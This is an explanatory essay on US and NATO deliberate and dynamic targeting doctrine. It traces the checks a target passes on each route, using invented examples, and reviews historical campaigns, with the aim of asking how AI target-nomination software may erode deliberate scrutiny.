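# Deliberate and dynamic targeting when machines nominate the targets

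## What are deliberate and dynamic targeting?

Deliberate and dynamic targeting are the two procedures the United States and its NATO allies use to choose what to attack in war and arrange the attack. Deliberate targeting covers targets that a military staff knows about early enough to study, approve and write into a plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up, or become worth attacking, after the day's plan has gone out.

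Most of what outsiders can learn about either procedure comes from doctrine, the official guidance that armed forces publish on how to conduct operations. American commanders must follow doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise, but it is not a record of what a staff did in a given operation. The main American text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, covers the air side in more detail, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is the alliance's version. The three largely agree on the basics.

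### Targets and nominations

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for action. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. Because the force is still considering it, a target is only a candidate for action. NATO warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and that somebody has to make a legal assessment first. The U.S. Air Force treats a potential target as important only to the extent that it enables an enemy activity that the commander needs to affect.

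Targeting can include actions that don't use weapons. In one U.S. Air Force example, an enemy buys satellite pictures before a war has begun. Planners might ask diplomats to persuade the country selling the pictures to stop, or ask another department to buy up the satellite's bandwidth. Most of the controversy, and everything that follows, is about strikes with weapons.

Targeting is mostly office work that starts long before anyone fires. US regional commands keep databases of targets in peacetime, with a folder of intelligence on each. When American forces began bombing Libya in 2011, a specialist support unit, the Air Force Targeting Center, developed about 75 percent of the targets, according to remarks by Major General Margaret Woodward that the U.S. Air Force reprinted.

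Deliberate and dynamic targeting both belong to the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases that can overlap. First, a commander sets objectives. Second, analysts develop targets that bear on those objectives, and the staff ranks them. Third, specialists work out which available weapons or other means would have the wanted effect. Fourth, the commander approves a list of targets and assigns forces to them. Fifth, the units plan and carry out their missions. Sixth, analysts assess the results to inform the next round.

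A target enters the process through a nomination, a proposal that a force consider a given object or person for attack. An analyst, a unit in the field or, now, a piece of software can make one. Students make two kinds of nomination in the exercises in the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). They first nominate things for development, which asks analysts to start work on them. Later, once targets have folders, students can nominate them for the prioritised list, from which the commander assigns forces. A program that "nominates targets" could be doing either, and the difference matters because only the second kind of nomination presupposes that somebody has done the analysis.

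### The tasking cycle

Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in their timing relative to the tasking cycle. Air forces fight from an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft and other means to targets for a period of normally 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force says each order takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Since a new order has to come out every day, a headquarters usually has about five in progress at once.

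On a Thursday, for example, crews fly that day's order while analysts assess the results of Wednesday's. Friday's order is in production. The staff is developing targets and matching weapons to them for Saturday's order, and is still settling objectives for Sunday's.

Suppose an analyst finds an ammunition store on Thursday morning. If the ammunition will still be there at the weekend, the analyst can propose the store for Saturday's or Sunday's order, through deliberate targeting. If the enemy will have emptied the store by nightfall, the combat operations division, which runs the current day's operations at the air headquarters, has to deal with it through dynamic targeting. The building and its neighbours are the same in both cases.

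For these same-day targets the staff works through six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means identifying the target and establishing exactly where it is, and "target" means choosing a weapon, reviewing the restrictions and getting approval. The staff may have only minutes to complete all six steps. The U.S. Air Force maintains that the steps differ from those of deliberate targeting only in timing, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a staff may know a target in less detail when it strikes this way.

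The U.S. Air Force gives practical reasons for the three- or four-day cycle. Commanders need enough notice to have aircraft and crews ready, distances are long, and planners want time to see how the campaign is going and to fit together the requirements of the army, navy and other components. Staffs check targets during those days, but the Air Force does not base the cycle's length on how long checking takes. The length can change with the commander's direction and the needs of the theatre. So the time staffs have to examine a target closely exists largely for other reasons, and a commander who no longer needed the time for those reasons could shorten it.

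Not every force follows the same schedule. Cyberspace units and most space units work from separate orders. Special operations forces plan on a 96-hour cycle in a major war, but in smaller contingencies they often work within the dynamic targeting process or drive it.

### Four kinds of target

In military doctrine, deliberate targeting produces planned targets, which are either scheduled or on-call. Dynamic targeting handles targets of opportunity, which are either unplanned or unanticipated.

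A scheduled target is one that a force will strike at a set time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) gives an invented example. A land commander asks for an attack on two bridges within the next 24 hours. The overall commander approves, the air staff picks aimpoints, bombs and aircraft, the mission goes on the tasking order, and crews fly it the following day. They damage the bridges enough to stop vehicles and people on foot. Twelve hours later, the air staff receives an order to hit the bridges again. The land commander had wanted the spans in the river to block barges carrying enemy supplies, but nobody had told the planners. The second strike achieves this 36 hours late. A nomination that gives only a location leaves out the reason for the attack, which determines what would count as success.

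On-call targets have an attack planned against them but no scheduled time for it. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a building under watch that becomes a target only when a critical person, group or piece of equipment arrives. A mission prepared in advance can then go ahead. Staffs plan for on-call targets through deliberate targeting but normally strike them through dynamic targeting.

An unplanned target is one that the force knows about but has not selected for the current cycle. The 2018 edition of the American doctrine calls such targets "unscheduled", while the Air Force and the 2007 edition call them "unplanned", the term used here. For example, a fuel depot may have been on the target list for months and been nominated this week, but left off the prioritised list because other targets mattered more. If an armoured column pulls in to refuel on Thursday afternoon, the depot becomes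 important enough to assign an aircraft to it. Its target folder already exists, so only its priority has changed.

Unanticipated targets are those that the force did not know about or did not expect to find there, so they are on no target list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recount that on 16 September 2003 an American gunship attacked a group outside a remote Afghan village, and that evening a drone picked up about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley. The staff used the sighting to plan further attacks in the area. When an unanticipated target requires a strike within the current cycle, the staff handles it dynamically. It can develop and check other unanticipated targets and put them on the list for later.

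The Joint Chiefs of Staff add a rule that all targets except unanticipated ones should come from deliberate targeting. On paper, then, the slow work on three of the four kinds is done before the day of the strike, and even the unplanned depot has a folder. Dynamic targeting in doctrine is mostly a quick decision about something analysts have already had time to examine, and it depends on that earlier work.

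### Two common errors

"Deliberate" and "dynamic" describe when a staff identifies a target and acts on it, not what kind of target it is. People often take "deliberate" to mean fixed targets and "dynamic" to mean mobile ones, which the U.S. Air Force explicitly calls a mistake. The confusion is understandable because planned missions do typically go against targets that stay put. But the Air Force's tasking cycle is flexible enough for staffs to plan attacks on most mobile targets in advance, and a building that has stood in the same place for forty years becomes a dynamic target if someone decides to hit it the same afternoon.

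An attack on a time-sensitive target can be planned in advance, so it is also an error to treat "time-sensitive" as another word for "dynamic". The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operation, gives time-sensitive targets priority because they threaten friendly forces, or soon will, or because they are valuable and will shortly be gone. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of another bridge, which a land commander wants brought down at a particular hour to trap an enemy force. The attack is planned, and the target is time-sensitive. If the enemy then moves faster than expected and is about to cross, the commander may want to treat the bridge differently, but it is still time-sensitive.

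American doctrine has been unclear about whether time-sensitive targets must go through dynamic targeting. In one passage the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that they must, the usual example being a mobile missile that is known to exist but hasn't been located. In a diagram a few pages later, they place time-sensitive targets under both deliberate and dynamic targeting. NATO is clearer, allowing either route depending on the time available. The American passages can be reconciled if most time-sensitive targets are struck through dynamic targeting after much deliberate preparation, which is how the Joint Chiefs of Staff described it in 2007. Officers also call some targets time-sensitive when they are merely important, such as an enemy headquarters, and the U.S. Air Force worries that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike.

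### Where the words come from, and NATO's variations

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) sorted targets into "planned" and "immediate", with the same four subtypes. The April 2007 edition replaced these terms with "deliberate" and "dynamic", which describe the procedure rather than the target. In 2002, immediate targets were those that came too late for "the normal targeting process". The 2007 edition gave dynamic targeting its own sequence of steps inside the main cycle, an addition the Joint Chiefs justified by citing lessons from recent operations. Dynamic targeting was already a standard procedure years before the software at issue here.

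NATO defines deliberate and dynamic targeting in nearly the same terms as the United States, but it adds a category, "combat engagement", for action against an adversary, outside self-defence, when events move too fast even for dynamic targeting. NATO also defines a target more broadly, to include areas as well as objects and people, and the intended effects include changes in how people think and behave. The United States entered a formal reservation to that definition of a target and keeps the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition targeting.

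### The question

Software now does part of this work. Some programs detect objects, such as vehicles or launchers, in pictures from drones and satellites. Others merge those detections with the rest of the intelligence, then propose and rank targets for an officer to consider. The company Palantir built the best-known such platform, the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine intelligence and manage targeting.

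The definitions of deliberate and dynamic targeting all depend on whether a target is included in an order before it closes. That made sense while proposals arrived at the pace of human analysts. If they instead arrive continuously and officers approve each one within minutes, whether the deliberate route survives depends on how a staff uses the speed. It could fill the same orders sooner and spend the hours saved on scrutiny, which would preserve the deliberate route and might even improve it. Or it could assign each approved target to the next free aircraft. The targets would still have folders and a place on a list, and many would count as planned on paper, though nobody had spent more time on them than on a target of opportunity.

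## What checks does a target pass on each route?

A planned target passes about a dozen checks between an analyst's first note and the last damage report, and different people make most of them. A target of opportunity passes fewer, in less time, and the same few people may make several. Two invented targets show the difference. One is a workshop where an enemy army seems to service its missile launchers. It stands next to a clinic on the edge of a town. The other is a single launcher on the road.

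The 2018 publication of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives the fullest public description of the checks. The U.S. Air Force refers its readers to a copy of the joint publication that opens only with a military access card, so the current wording may differ.

### Is the workshop worth attacking?

In the first phase of the joint targeting cycle, the joint force commander issues objectives and targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, the actions units may take, and who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. Nobody has looked at the workshop yet, but officers will later ask whether striking it serves the objectives, and vague objectives make it hard to reject any target. The U.S. Air Force warns that targeting separated from objectives becomes "target servicing", in which a staff just matches the weapons it has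 to the targets it has.

In the second phase, analysts study the enemy's missile force as a system before turning to single buildings. The system includes launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and roads. Analysts estimate how much each part contributes and how easily an attack would disrupt it. For the workshop, they would ask whether the mechanics could move to another garage, how many spare launchers the enemy has, and how soon the loss would reduce the number of missiles fired. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this delay "depth", and a target with a lot of it may not be worth hitting in a short war. This analysis guards against a well-aimed attack on something the enemy can do without. The Joint Targeting School (2017) teaches that the analysis needs so much intelligence that it must start well before operations and draw on peacetime material.

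If the workshop still looks important, an analyst nominates it for development and opens an electronic target folder. This is a set of linked web pages holding the intelligence, planning and legal information about the building under a unique identifier. Development then has three stages:

- At the basic stage, analysts record enough to identify the building and describe what it does. It goes on a list of nominations that need more work.
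- At the intermediate stage, the folder has to meet a fuller standard and pass the command's own quality control. The workshop then becomes a candidate target.
- At the advanced stage, specialists add the detail that an attack requires, including aimpoints, the exact spots that weapons should hit.

Certified analysts measure each aimpoint's coordinates in three dimensions. If a clinic is next door, an error of a few dozen metres could matter more than anything else in the target's folder. Only targets that somebody has put forward for an upcoming order need the most detailed weapon calculations, so many folders stay incomplete by design.

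The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out what each stage requires for facilities, people, equipment, organisations and virtual targets, and includes a sample checklist. Only designated producers can create, change or delete entries in the controlled part of the central military database, and other contributors must submit their changes for review. A joint force short of analysts can hand the work to other organisations, but it remains responsible for ensuring that the result meets the commander's requirements. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the same instruction's warning, printed in bold, that in extreme cases careless target development can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

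The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a "fully developed" target in two ways, one stricter than the other. For target development, the target must have been through all three stages, and there must be enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack. For dynamic targeting, they require only enough intelligence. A launcher that analysts have studied for ten minutes can therefore count as fully developed, so a commander can learn little from the label about how closely anybody looked.

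### Is it really a workshop?

Vetting checks whether the building is what the folder describes. Intelligence agencies outside the joint force, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the CIA, review the case. They may catch a mistaken identification or a second use that the first analysts missed, such as the same mechanics also repairing the town's ambulances. They can also point out what intelligence they would lose if the workshop and its telephones were destroyed.

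The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional, and the commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have a dual use. The Joint Chiefs argue that vetting everything would strain the agencies and leave less time for the targets that most need it. That is a fair point, but optional vetting relies on someone already having doubts about the target. A target mischaracterised with confidence would not look high-risk, so it might never go to the agencies. The agencies also cannot veto a strike. They tell the commander how uncertain the case is, and the commander may strike anyway.

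A target validation board, or a similar body, then checks whether striking the workshop would follow the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how forces may fire. This check is meant to prevent strikes that would be unlawful, break a political limit or no longer serve the plan, even when the target is a real enemy asset.

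A validation board is less likely to catch a false identification because it works from the description it receives. If a workshop closed last year and the building now houses families, the board could reason soundly from the outdated description and still be wrong about the building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refer to validating "vetted" candidates but make vetting optional. If a target seemed straightforward, its identification may depend entirely on the analysts who built the folder and the colleagues who checked it.

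### Target lists and the no-strike list

Once valid, the workshop goes on one of two lists. The joint target list holds targets that forces may attack without special restrictions. The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a requirement to call a particular agency first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses but American forces also need. The operations directorate of the joint staff manages both lists. Commanders, national agencies and the operations staff can all propose targets, and the joint force commander is ultimately responsible for validating them. A unit that wants to go beyond a restriction needs approval from the headquarters that imposed it.

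A restricted target can still be attacked, but only within set limits. These limits often protect the operation rather than civilians, by keeping a unit from destroying something its own side needs or interfering with another agency's work.

The no-strike list names objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect from attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the war. Some are listed because attacking them would damage relations with a population or a government. The intelligence directorate develops and maintains the list, working with the staff cell that coordinates strikes where there is one, and the coordination board makes sure it stays up to date.

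The staff add an object to the list when they characterise it as protected. This can happen long before a war, or on the day, when a sensor operator looks at a building and it turns out to be a clinic. In principle the clinic beside our workshop should already be on the list, because analysts studying the workshop would have looked at the buildings around it.

An object can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, such as turning a school into a barracks or a firing position. A hospital can lose its special protection if people use it for hostile acts other than defending themselves. Before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on a listed object, the responsible commander must ask for its removal from the list. Conversely, the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a building may no longer be a military objective once enemy troops abandon it.

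The no-strike list helps prevent attacks on well-known hospitals that someone might forget, but it does little to protect those its compilers don't know about. A clinic that opened last month has the same legal protection as one that has stood for fifty years, but a search of the list may find only the older one. A building's absence from the list doesn't make it a lawful target, so somebody still has to establish what the building is.

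### Who decides that the attack goes ahead?

In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the parts of the workshop that matter. They ask what would stop the repairs, whether an available weapon could do it and whether the force has permission to use that weapon there. Trained and certified staff also estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property for each type of weapon, and cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the decision to strike must not rest on a number alone.

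Meanwhile, one of the component commanders, who lead the air, land, maritime or special operations forces, nominates the workshop for a coming order. The staff merges the nominations into a draft prioritised list. The list can contain more targets than the force has weapons or aircraft for, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The force may still strike a target below the line or leave one above it unstruck.

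The joint targeting coordination board reviews the list, usually under the deputy commander, the head of operations or a component commander. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's model agenda, members review progress over the past 24 hours, hear the commander's broad guidance for the next 72 hours, go over the components' main operations for the next 24 hours, and then approve the list if they have the authority. They check for strikes that conflict with another component's plans, duplicated effort, and priorities that no longer match the commander's. An intelligence agency can raise its concerns again at this stage, especially if validation was long ago.

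According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the board keeps a "macro-level view", avoids getting too involved in tactical decisions, and leaves most disputes about particular targets to the staff below it. It does not examine each building in turn. The board might notice that nobody had mentioned the clinic, but the process set out in doctrine does not depend on it to do so.

The command's legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, reviews both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces rather than acting at one fixed step, and should be available at every level of command. For the workshop, the adviser asks whether it is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and whether the plan follows the rules of engagement. The adviser could catch an assumption that everyone else has stopped noticing, such as that a garage is military because soldiers once parked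 there, but the commander makes the decision.

The commander, or somebody with delegated authority, can approve the draft list, reject it or change it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff specified in their 2013 edition that changes can include adding or removing targets and choosing how to attack a particular one. The decision is a check on everything before it, because one person has to weigh the military purpose against the risks and answer for the result. But that person normally works from summaries, since component staffs condense the folders into short target briefs and the joint force commander hears a briefing on the plan as a whole. If an analyst recorded a doubt deep in the workshop's folder, the person who decides will hear of it only if staff keep it in both rounds of condensing.

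### The strike and the damage report

After approval, component staffs issue tasking orders and the fifth phase begins. Planners in the flying unit work out the route, timing and delivery. They should have access to the folder and the reasoning behind the nomination, and they can discuss problems with the staff who chose the weapon. That way, a unit might find out that the weapon data are out of date, or that its plan would demolish a whole building when the commander only needs one hall out of use.

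The target may have changed since validation, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for another check during execution. The staff asks whether the workshop still contributes to the objectives, whether its location is right and how the strike would affect friendly forces. If it becomes apparent that the workshop is no longer a lawful objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Planned targets also go through the six steps of dynamic targeting, but mostly to confirm earlier decisions. The 2018 publication gives no number of days after which a validation expires. The thoroughness of the second check therefore depends on the staff, the sensors they have free and how many other targets they have that day.

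The sixth phase, combat assessment, includes battle damage assessment, which has three reporting stages:

1. The first report covers physical damage, and its basic question is whether the weapon hit. It is due one to two hours after the information arrives and usually rests on a single source, such as video from the aircraft.
2. The second report is due four to six hours after the information arrives. Analysts combine sources to judge whether the workshop can still repair launchers and how long it would take to recover, and may recommend another attack.
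3. The third report is daily and covers the larger system, in this case the missile force.

The deadlines start when information arrives, not when the weapon explodes, so the assessment may stay blank if clouds hide the town for two days. Analysts can fill the gap with a prediction based on past weapon performance, but they should replace it as evidence comes in. They also grade their confidence in physical damage as confirmed, probable or possible, and allow for an enemy who disguises or fakes damage.

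These reports keep a commander from counting a working target as destroyed, or from bombing a wreck again. Analysts also report collateral damage at this point. But the first report is a weak test of the original identification. If a bomb lands exactly on its aimpoint, the report will record a hit even if the building was never a workshop. The later reports are more likely to expose the mistake, if the analysts ask why launchers keep appearing in good repair. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that, ideally, the person who developed the target should help assess it. That person knows best what effect the damage should have had, though an analyst new to the target might be quicker to question the target folder.

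### The launcher on the road

The launcher may be gone in twenty minutes, so the staff can't send it through a three-day planning cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible beforehand. The regional command's peacetime folders should already cover launchers of this type. Only the joint force commander can designate them as time-sensitive targets, after weighing and accepting the higher risk of acting fast. Before a launcher appears, the staff also sets priorities, identification criteria and rules for coordination, and rehearses with the units involved. Intelligence staff mark out the areas where launchers are likely to appear.

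Standing guidance also sets how much risk to civilians the people on duty may accept. In a major war, the commander might accept more risk to quickly destroy a launcher carrying a weapon of mass destruction. In a limited operation, the same launcher could require slower and more detailed coordination. The time available therefore depends partly on the launcher and partly on a decision made weeks earlier.

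Here is how the six steps would go.

In the **find** step, a drone detects a long vehicle under trees. Staff ask whether it could be a target and whether it needs action now. If it can wait, they pass it to deliberate targeting. If it turns out to be a protected object, they can put it on the no-strike list, and if they can't tell, they keep looking. Asking whether it can wait is a safeguard because it keeps less urgent targets out of the faster process.

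**Fix.** Operators point more sensors at the vehicle and may identify it by its appearance, its electronic signals or systems that distinguish friend from foe. This should keep them from mistaking a timber lorry for a launcher, which it can resemble from above. They also estimate how long the opportunity will last, which affects how much more checking they have time for.

**Track.** Operators have to keep the vehicle in view until the staff can judge the result of the attack. If it drives under a bridge, they could mistake a different lorry coming out for the target. If they lose the vehicle, they will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well.

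Most of the remaining checks happen in the **target** step. Operations staff validate the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. They consult the no-strike and restricted lists, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage, confirm that no friendly forces are in the way and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this work can take a long time, and allow staffs to begin parts of it during the earlier steps. Choosing a weapon before the identification is finished does no harm as long as somebody still waits for the identification before the strike goes ahead.

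In the **engage** step, the order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it. Checks of the vehicle's identity continue during the attack, in case a bus pulls up beside it.

In the **assess** step, the crew or the staff report whether the weapon hit. They don't normally recommend a second attack on this evidence alone, but the commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss. Fuller damage reports then follow, as they would for the workshop.

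The coordination board deals with future operations, so it doesn't review the launcher. The head of operations or the component commanders handle changes on the day. The six steps don't include vetting either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined a timeframe for "expedited" vetting in 2016, but their later publication describes the targets that reach validation in the fourth step as already vetted. That may be true of a type of launcher that agencies have studied for years, but it can't be true of a target nobody expected.

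The amount of advance checking behind a dynamic strike therefore depends on the target. An unplanned target such as the fuel depot has a folder and a validation, though both may be out of date. Analysts know the launcher's type but not its location, so they may have an excellent file on its engine, crew and missiles but nothing on the farmhouse it has parked behind. An unanticipated target might have no file, in which case analysts have only the general rules and whatever the sensors show.

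Fewer people can also be involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to carry out all the steps alone, with much shorter coordination and approval. Analysts, a quality controller, a validation board, a lawyer, a commander and the unit's planners all considered the workshop before anyone attacked it. If the aircraft's crew mistake a lorry for a launcher, far fewer people can object.

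The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the same general standards of care apply to deliberate and dynamic targets. The table compares what those standards involve in practice for each.

| Check | Workshop: deliberate targeting | Launcher: dynamic targeting | Change on the dynamic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to objectives | Analysts study the whole missile force | The commander has already made launchers a priority | Done in advance |
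| Target development | Three stages, with quality control | Enough intelligence to meet operational and legal requirements | Compressed |
| Target folder | Covers this building and its surroundings | Covers the type of launcher, not where it has stopped | Partly done in advance |
| Vetting | Agencies review doubtful cases if the commander asks | No stage for it in the six steps | Absent on the day |
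| Validation | A board decides | Operations staff decide in the "target" step | Compressed |
| No-strike and restricted lists | Staff review them during planning | Staff consult them before approval | Kept, using lists prepared in advance |
| Weapon choice and collateral damage estimate | Specialists compare several options | Staff work through the options in the time left | Compressed |
| Coordination board | Reviews the coming day's plan as a whole | Does not handle the current day | Absent, though it can set priorities beforehand |
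| Legal review | A lawyer reviews target selection and force assignment | A lawyer is on call, and rules of engagement already exist | Compressed, partly done in advance |
| Approval | The commander or a delegate approves a list | An officer with delegated authority approves the strike | Kept, often at a lower level |
| Identification before attack | Confirms what the folder describes | Establishes what the vehicle is for the first time | Kept, and more depends on it |
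| Damage assessment | Three reporting stages | A quick first look, then the same three stages | Kept |

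## Was the line between the two routes firm before AI?

The line was not firm in American practice. Most American strikes in Iraq in 2003 and in the war against Islamic State from 2014 were dynamic. Some officers also used procedures that did not fit either route.

### Planned targets run out

In principle, dynamic targeting draws on work that analysts finished earlier, so it needs a stock of prepared targets. Smith, in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, looked at six American air campaigns, from Bosnia in 1995 to the war against Islamic State, and concluded that planned lists always run out. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States had watched the Iraqi armed forces for a decade and had a campaign plan with 4,000 potential targets, but the prioritised list held only three days' worth of targets when the war began. In Libya in 2011, the coalition used up its first set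 of strategic targets within a few days. Smith blames both inadequate planning and enemies who adapt, hide and disperse, so better preparation would solve only part of the problem.

Once the list is short, somebody has to find more targets while the aircraft are flying. In 2003, a 25-person cell at the air headquarters developed over 3,000 targets in three weeks without AI, or roughly 140 a day, and assigned more than 2,000 of them for attack.

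### Efforts to speed things up

Commanders had been trying to shorten the process for fleeting targets since at least the 1990s. The main worry was mobile missiles, which Iraq had dispersed in 1991 to protect them. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Targeting* (1997), a manual for all four services, describes a process that could take months for the nuclear war plan and a few minutes for an enemy missile. For urgent cases, the manual advises commanders to set up "quickfire" links from sensor to weapon, with conditions agreed beforehand for bypassing the normal channels.

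The centre allowed commanders to skip coordination altogether only in rare cases, such as ballistic missiles with nuclear, biological or chemical warheads. It asked them to weigh the threat against the risk of killing their own side's troops or of two units attacking the same launcher. That calculation did not include civilians near the launcher, though the law of war and the rules of engagement still applied. The centre's successor restricts distribution of ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), so outsiders cannot check how the procedure has changed.

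In Kosovo in 1999, the air headquarters had no team for dynamic targeting, which slowed the search for dispersed Serbian forces. By the Afghan campaign of 2001, better data links had made fast strikes routine, but the haste contributed to more civilian casualties than expected.

Special operations forces in Iraq then built a campaign around speed, using a cycle called "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse". A team raided a house and collected phones, papers and prisoners, analysts searched the material and questioned the prisoners for the next name, and another team could go after that person, sometimes the same night. In the first decade after the attacks of September 2001, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021), air force intelligence staff likewise turned to hunting leaders and financiers, mainly through dynamic targeting. But soldiers on a raid may discover at the door that they have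 the wrong house, a safeguard that an air strike lacks.

Meanwhile, the Air Force neglected the deliberate route. According to Michael Landers's chapter in Hayworth's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2023), the Air Force concluded in its 2012 plan for rebuilding its targeting staff that its capacity for deliberate planning had atrophied. Three years later an unnamed intelligence general complained, "We've become a reactive force." The Air Force had abolished its specialist career for targeting officers in the 1990s, so the decline had begun before the raids in Iraq.

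### "Planned Dynamic"

When the United States began bombing Islamic State in August 2014, it had no validated targets for the campaign. Gary Beckett, an Air Force reserve lieutenant colonel studying at the Air War College, later asked five officers, ranging from lieutenant colonel to major general, how the targeting had gone. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (Beckett, 2020) reports that all but one thought the deliberate cycle was unresponsive. One general recalled waiting weeks for US Central Command to approve the choice of weapons.

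Beckett identifies three causes: too few people to process the intelligence, too few surveillance aircraft and too much repeated vetting. One officer said that targets went through at least seven different bodies. Another said that separate offices each repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the estimate of collateral damage.

Some of this was surely waste, but Beckett asked about speed and bottlenecks, not about how many bad targets the reviews had stopped. Some of the delay also came from scarce resources. The one officer who didn't regard intelligence as a limiting factor had supported the battle for Mosul, which had priority at the time, while those working on Syria complained of a shortage of surveillance aircraft. More analysts and drones might have shortened the wait without removing any check.

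A strike cell, a small team that watches drone video and directs air strikes for forces on the ground, invented a faster procedure that it called "Planned Dynamic". According to Beckett, the procedure "circumvented joint doctrine" and could produce a strike in as little as three hours. The three-hour figure comes from a single interview with Major General Andrew Croft, who had been the deputy commander for air at the coalition's land headquarters.

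Beckett does not say which steps the procedure kept or skipped. The best evidence comes from a RAND Corporation history of the campaign, *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021), which found that officials used a similar term, "deliberate-dynamic", in two senses. Some meant a target that had gone through the full deliberate process but had no set strike time, which doctrine already calls an on-call target. Others meant strikes that the task force or its land headquarters planned in advance, within a few days, to support troops fighting for a town.

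The second sense is close to Planned Dynamic, and both accounts connect the procedure with the land headquarters, but they may not describe exactly the same thing. The procedure Tarini and colleagues describe kept some target development and advance planning. It skipped the air operations centre's process, which took four to six weeks by one general's account. That is much longer than the three or four days needed to prepare a tasking order, probably because the shorter figure excludes the time spent developing the target. It is unclear whether the faster procedure kept an outside review, but three hours would have left little time to involve seven bodies.

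Authority to approve strikes also moved down the ranks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the task force commander gave it to the one-star generals who oversaw the strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later, the next commander passed it to colonels in the cells, which gave the cells enough approving officers to work around the clock.

Meanwhile, the deliberate route recovered. In 2014 the coalition had bombed small refineries and other easily identified oil sites, but Islamic State had repaired them. In the spring of 2015, American special operations forces raided a site in Syria and brought back detailed records of the group's oil business. Analysts used the records to work out which installations mattered most, and in October the coalition began a systematic campaign to disable each one for six months to a year. Officials estimated that by the following August, the group's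 monthly oil income had fallen from $30 million to $15 million.

Legal concerns kept the coalition from attacking the group's tanker trucks until November 2015. Before the first attack, two aircraft dropped leaflets warning the drivers to leave. A staff with twenty minutes to hit a moving launcher doesn't have time to prepare a warning like this.

The general who took over the air campaign in 2015 called the deliberate process "broken", but Smith thinks it was mostly underused, since it produced results within months of getting attention. Beckett's officers could still be right about its speed, because fighters defending a street may be gone by the afternoon, whereas an oil plant will still be there in six weeks. This was the only one of the six campaigns to move from mainly dynamic strikes to a sustained deliberate effort, yet 85 percent of its strikes were dynamic. It is unclear how Planned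 Dynamic strikes were counted in that figure.

### Divisions that drop their plans

Army divisions, which usually have more than 10,000 soldiers, show the same preference in training. They practise in Warfighter exercises, large simulations in which a headquarters fights an imaginary enemy. Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors staffs in these exercises, draws on several of them in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*. He reports that divisions uniformly abandon their deliberate targeting plan on the day of execution and find and strike targets dynamically.

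Odom attributes this partly to commanders who think the deliberate process is inflexible and unworkable, but much of his explanation is technological. A division used to find targets with ground radars, forward observers and cavalry, which had limited range and were slow to move, so its staff had to predict where the enemy would be. Now the division can redirect a satellite or drone by tens or hundreds of kilometres almost at once, and its weapons reach far enough that distance is a secondary concern. The staff therefore has less reason to predict where an artillery battery will be in three days.

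Many of the plans may never have been specific enough to follow. Odom thinks deliberate targeting requires search areas of one or two square kilometres. But the divisions drew much larger ones and left them unchanged throughout the 96-hour targeting cycle.

Divisions also don't record battle damage separately for deliberate and dynamic targets, so they don't know which process produced which results. This makes it hard to tell whether AI is eroding the deliberate route, because there is no earlier record to compare with.

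Odom does not think either route is better overall. Deliberate targeting lets a division develop and attack more targets. Staff do most of the coordination beforehand, match the best sensor and weapon to each target, and have time to request extra aircraft or outside analysts. They can also include methods that don't use weapons, such as jamming. Its main weakness is that it adapts poorly when the situation changes.

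Dynamic targeting is more flexible and, in Odom's sense, more accurate, because the division aims at where the enemy is instead of where a planner expected it to be. Accuracy here means hitting a target, not identifying it correctly. The drawbacks are that targets may move while staff redirect aircraft, the weapon is often not the best one for the job, and analysts have less time to understand the wider battle.

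Odom gives no figures, and an exercise against a simulated army can't show how often a real division would misidentify a building. But his account is useful as evidence of habit, because the staffs had a deliberate plan and still chose to work without it.

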